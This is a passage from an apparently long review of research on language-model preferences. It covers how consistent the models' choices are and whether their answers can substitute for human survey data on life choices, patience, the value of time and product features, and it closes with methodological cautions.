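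Mazeika and colleagues handled indecision differently, by pooling a model's answers across both orders of the options. A model that answered "A" both times had chosen each option once, which counted as an even split. Pooling made their fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But an even split could come from a model that is indifferent or from one that alternates between two strong, opposite preferences. Offering "equal" and "it depends" as separate answers could help distinguish these cases, and researchers should report how often models choose each one.

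In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions about principles and then put them in specific scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two answers. It therefore had no stated preference to compare with its choices in the scenarios, and was left out of the comparison. Staying neutral in general but choosing in specific cases may be sensible, since, for example, the right amount of risk depends on the investment.

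For the other two models, Gu and colleagues measured how much the share of answers favouring a principle changed between the general questions and the scenarios. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, it was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini, and on questions about fairness it was 20 and 25.

Some of these gaps come from comparing different questions. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. In the matching scenarios, someone who had contributed 5% less than others wanted equal bonuses, and GPT-4.1 had to explain why. It blamed self-interest when the person was a colleague, but cited the difficulty of measuring performance when the person was "you". This is a double standard about motives, but GPT-4.1 didn't have to say how to divide the bonuses in either scenario.

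### Does a preferred outcome change the work?

Both studies also used hypothetical scenarios, so their "revealed" preferences are still answers about imaginary cases. A stronger test is whether a preference affects how well a model performs on another task.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models perform better when success leads to an outcome they prefer. The researchers fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes, and every set of utilities predicted more than 85% of new choices correctly. They then gave a model the same task twice, with success leading to an outcome it ranked high in one version and low in the other. Judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on performance.

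*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports mixed results for five models on tasks involving organizations or other entities that they liked to different degrees. Two models were slightly more accurate when the task favoured an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no difference. None showed a significant effect on longer agentic tasks.

The choices can still be meaningful despite these results. A person may prefer one charity to another and still do equally careful work for both, and a company would want the same from its software. But given these results, a company could use a fitted utility to predict which option a model will recommend in a similar setting, but not how hard the model will work once someone else has chosen.

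## Whether model choices can stand in for human preference data

A model can make consistent choices and still be a poor substitute for survey respondents. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was consistently close to risk-neutral in simple gambles, whereas people are usually risk-averse.

A model could also correctly predict the choices of whichever group the prompt names, such as retired Texans or Danish students, without having a stable preference of its own. Researchers who simulate respondents often ask for this kind of prediction. The prompt in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tells the model to adopt the persona of a particular respondent and not to express "an AI opinion".

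Matching average human choices also isn't enough for a model to stand in for people. Suppose half of all travellers always take the cheaper of two flights and the other half always take the faster one. A model that chose between the flights at random would match this even split on average. But if the slow flight became more expensive than the fast one, every traveller would take the fast flight, while the model would still pick it only half the time.

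### Choosing between two lives

The best evidence for using model choices in place of human preference data comes from Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026). In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, they gave GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

A research assistant wrote 28 stories, each covering a fictional person's work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers varied the person's household income, age at death (60 to 90) and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. About 2,900 people made 29,748 choices, which the researchers weighted to represent American adults. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American. In one version of the prompt it answered immediately with a letter, and in another it reasoned first.

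| | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Made the same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |

GPT-5.4's choice was therefore a better guide to what a person would choose than another person's choice was.

### Why beating one person is a limited test

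Suppose that in every pair 70% of people choose one story and 30% choose the other. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always picks the more popular story agrees with a random person 70% of the time, without any information about that person. Even a program that picks the less popular story in a quarter of the pairs agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is more often than another random person would.

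Abdel Haq and colleagues similarly warn against concluding that models know our preferences better than we do. They estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4's immediate answers. They also estimate that about 20% of people truly prefer the less popular story in a typical pair. After allowing for both, they find that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned. The standard errors on these figures are about 12 percentage points.

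A group of people is a harder benchmark. The researchers' estimates of noise and disagreement imply that a vote among five respondents would correlate with another person's choice at about 0.32, and a vote among nine at about 0.36. A single GPT-5.4 query does about as well as five people when the model answers immediately and as well as nine when it reasons first. That is impressive for one query, but adding more people to the vote would raise its correlation to as much as about 0.41. Asking GPT-5.4 the same question many times would raise its correlation only to 0.36 without reasoning and 0.38 with it.

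### How much a longer life is worth

A model can predict which story people prefer without accurately estimating how much income they would give up to live longer. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore also compared willingness to pay, measured in income.

They first valued each of the 28 stories as a whole. These values cover everything the researchers did not vary separately, such as relationships and careers. GPT-5.4's immediate answers matched people's well. Its values explained 84% of the variation in the human values, and the differences between stories were the same size on average. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, the share of variation explained fell to 58%.

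The results for individual attributes were less consistent. The researchers could measure the value people placed on only two attributes precisely enough for a useful comparison: a longer life and hardship at work. They also tested older and smaller OpenAI models.

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value of a longer life, relative to people's | Weight on hardship, relative to people's |
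|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, immediate | 0.33 | 44% higher | 32% lower |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.36 | 126% higher | 75% higher |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 5% lower | 20% higher |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 72% lower | 34% higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 31% lower | 31% lower |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 51% lower | 45% lower |
| o3 | 0.36 | 42% higher | 76% higher |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | 21% higher | 65% higher |

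The models that best predicted people's choices did not have the most human-like values. GPT-4o came closest to people on both attributes, although it was one of the weaker predictors. Researchers would not have known to choose it without the human survey.

Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasize that they can't reject the hypothesis that GPT-5.4's immediate answers and people's answers imply equal values. That is partly because the comparison is imprecise. For a longer life, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% below the human value to 91% above it.

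The researchers also tried to improve predictions for individuals by telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and whether they had children, then adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk, money and work. This changed many of GPT-5.4's choices but hardly improved its predictions. With all the information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when GPT-5.4 answered immediately and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The study therefore supports using GPT-5.4 to estimate Americans' average preferences, but not those of a particular American.

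### Money sooner or later

Earlier models did much worse on choices about time. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and more tokens later. They asked in 22 languages and varied the implied interest rate from 5% to 200% a year.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate made no difference. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it was very impatient. When the researchers wrote the prompts in English and offered rewards in dollars, its choices implied a discount rate of 119% a year, which makes a dollar next year worth 46 cents today. The human studies they used for comparison found rates of 4% to 30%. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning made it more patient, though still less so than people.

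GPT-4's choices also varied with language. It chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. On average, it did so more often in languages that don't need a separate future tense, such as German and Mandarin, and earlier research had found the same pattern among people. But the ranking of the 22 languages by patience differed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a researcher comparing national patience would have reached different conclusions depending on the model version.

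Newer models are much more patient. *EconEvals* asked 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger amount later. Their choices implied interest rates ranging from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 15 of the 16, a single rate described the model's choices well. Giving the user one of 36 names made almost no difference in the six models tested, although adding a name is a much smaller change than translating the prompt.

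These rates are near the low end of the human range, but that may not mean the models have learned how patient people are. The prompt asked for an explanation, and a model that compared the offer with ordinary investment returns would give similar answers. Goli and Singh also told their models to act as survey participants, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.

Other recent tests are less reassuring. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire that measures how quickly a reward loses value with delay, and found that the rates for models were three to eight times lower than people's. By the questionnaire's usual formula, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and at least $87 to the models. Tak and colleagues found that most of the models they tested,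 including several with built-in reasoning, did not reliably become more willing to wait as the reward grew or the delay shrank.

In 2023, studies typically found that models were far more impatient than people. By 2026, they typically found that models were about as patient as people or more patient, so a model's match with people in one year may not hold in the next.

### Naming a country

Researchers often want to simulate a particular population. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment, and changed only the user's country. They covered 193 countries, with offers from $1 to $25.

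All five models required the most for Europeans, but the amounts differed between models. GLM-5.2 averaged $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged $20.70 and $13.10. Under one of three wordings, Mistral Large 3 required the maximum of $25 in every country.

For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, average income explained more than 80% of the differences between countries. This is plausible, because an hour's delay costs a high earner more, but it shows only that these two models associate the value of time with income. He and colleagues had no human answers to the same question. A measure of patience from human surveys explained less than 30% of the variation for every model.

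Agreement between models can't replace human answers either, because models often disagree. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices quickly became stable when the researchers repeated the question. But different sizes of Llama gave the same five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time. Most of these models must be wrong about any given population of travellers, however stable their answers are.

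### Simulated customers

Another approach is to simulate real individuals from what they have written. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) did this for conjoint analysis, a market research method that estimates the value of a product's features from people's choices or ratings. They collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. A search system then found each user's relevant posts, and GPT-5.1 used them to answer as that user.

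To test these simulated customers, the researchers found 163 posts in which a user compared two features and stated a preference, such as one type of panel over another. They gave the model only the user's earlier posts and asked which feature the user would prefer. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, but it also reports 149 correct answers out of 163, which would be 91.4%.

Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but guessing is an easy benchmark. If 80% of the users who compared two panels preferred the same one, a program that always picked that panel would be right 80% of the time without reading any posts. The researchers give examples in which the model correctly predicted an unusual preference, but they don't report how often always picking the more popular panel would have been right.

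The simulated customers then chose between 16 pairs of complete monitors. Panel type and resolution mattered most. The researchers acknowledge that they never showed the real users the same pairs. The monitors also had no prices, so the results can't show what anyone would pay for a better panel.

Xuan and colleagues had to adapt their questions to the model. When they asked it to rank many products, the long prompts led to inconsistent answers that often ignored the instructions. Menus of several products, which market researchers commonly use with people, also reduced consistency and made some features seem less important than they had in other formats. Asking the model to choose between two products worked best. This format is practical, but shoppers usually choose from more than two products, and consistent answers aren't necessarily closer to what people would choose.

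The published estimates imply that, even in paired comparisons, the simulated customers would choose one side about 62% of the time when the two monitors were equally attractive. That looks like position bias, which showing each pair in both orders would have measured.

### What a model can save

The strongest argument for simulated respondents is that they save time and money. People in the life-story survey took a median of 2.2 minutes per choice, which comes to roughly 1,100 hours in total. A model can answer the same questions quickly and cheaply, and it doesn't get tired. Abdel Haq and colleagues had GPT-4o compare a fixed life story with another whose income and lifespan varied across 100 combinations, and they repeated each comparison 50 times, which is more than any human respondent would sit through.

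The paper recommends using models in pilots to find out which attributes matter enough to include in a human survey. A mistake at that stage usually does little harm, because people still answer the final questions. But researchers have to be careful about dropping attributes. In the hotel experiment, people ranked the harbour view first but the models ranked the club first, so a pilot with GPT-4o might have led a researcher to drop the view.

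Goli and Singh suggest using the models' explanations to generate hypotheses. For instance, GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the delay grew, and researchers could test whether people also worry more about risk over longer delays. This use doesn't require the model's preferences to be accurate.

A more ambitious option is to combine the two kinds of data. The researcher puts some questions to both people and the model, measures how their answers differ, and uses the difference to correct the model's answers to a much larger set. The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between the human and model answers. The best such correction makes an estimate of an average as precise as if the human sample were 1/(1 − r²) times as large. At GPT-5.4's correlations of 0.33 and 0.36, unlimited model answers would improve precision only as much as adding about 12% to 15% more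 respondents.

Two other methods may save more, though both still need human data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a method of pooling human and model choices that produced efficiency gains of 25% to 80% in two conjoint studies. It also cites evidence that models' estimates of willingness to pay are often inaccurate or have the wrong sign, and that fine-tuning on human choices about the same type of product largely fixes this.

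### Variety, wording and memory

Simulated respondents often vary too little. In the earlier example, a program that always named the more popular story would predict that everyone would choose it, even though 30% of people prefer the other. A company using such a program might drop a product that almost a third of its customers want. Xuan and colleagues found that without the users' posts, their simulated customers all answered in much the same way. Raising the temperature wouldn't solve this, because it adds only random variation. Researchers should compare both the average and the spread of answers with human data.

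A second problem is that a researcher can get a desired result by choosing among harmless-looking prompt wordings, as Mohammadi's flight audit showed. The risk is greater when human results are already available, because the researcher can keep adjusting the prompt until the model matches them. Researchers could address this by fixing the prompt before looking at any human answers, or by adjusting it on one part of the human sample and reporting how well the model predicts the rest.

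A model's training data may also include the results it seems to predict. Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 before they published their survey, so it couldn't have copied their findings. It could still have learned from related research, such as the large literature on how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. This wouldn't matter to a company that only wants an accurate forecast, but it does matter when a researcher takes a match on a well-studied question as evidence that the model will also be right about a new product.

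Abdel Haq and colleagues also suggest using models to study people whom nobody can survey, such as past generations who left written records. This appealing idea removes the main safeguard, which is checking the model's answers against real human responses. They cite a warning by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan that researchers shouldn't substitute model answers for human ones without that check. For past generations, researchers could at most check the model against recorded behaviour, such as what people bought or where they moved.

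*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) proposes that researchers use human evidence to decide whether to trust, correct or abandon a model's answers. That evidence must concern the specific quantity they want to estimate. The paper cites a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's values for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of people's. Dividing by 0.9 would correct a value at the top of that range but leave one at the bottom 29% too low.

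The check against human data also has to use the same version of the model and the same way of answering. In the life-story study, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's value for a longer life from 44% above people's to 126% above.
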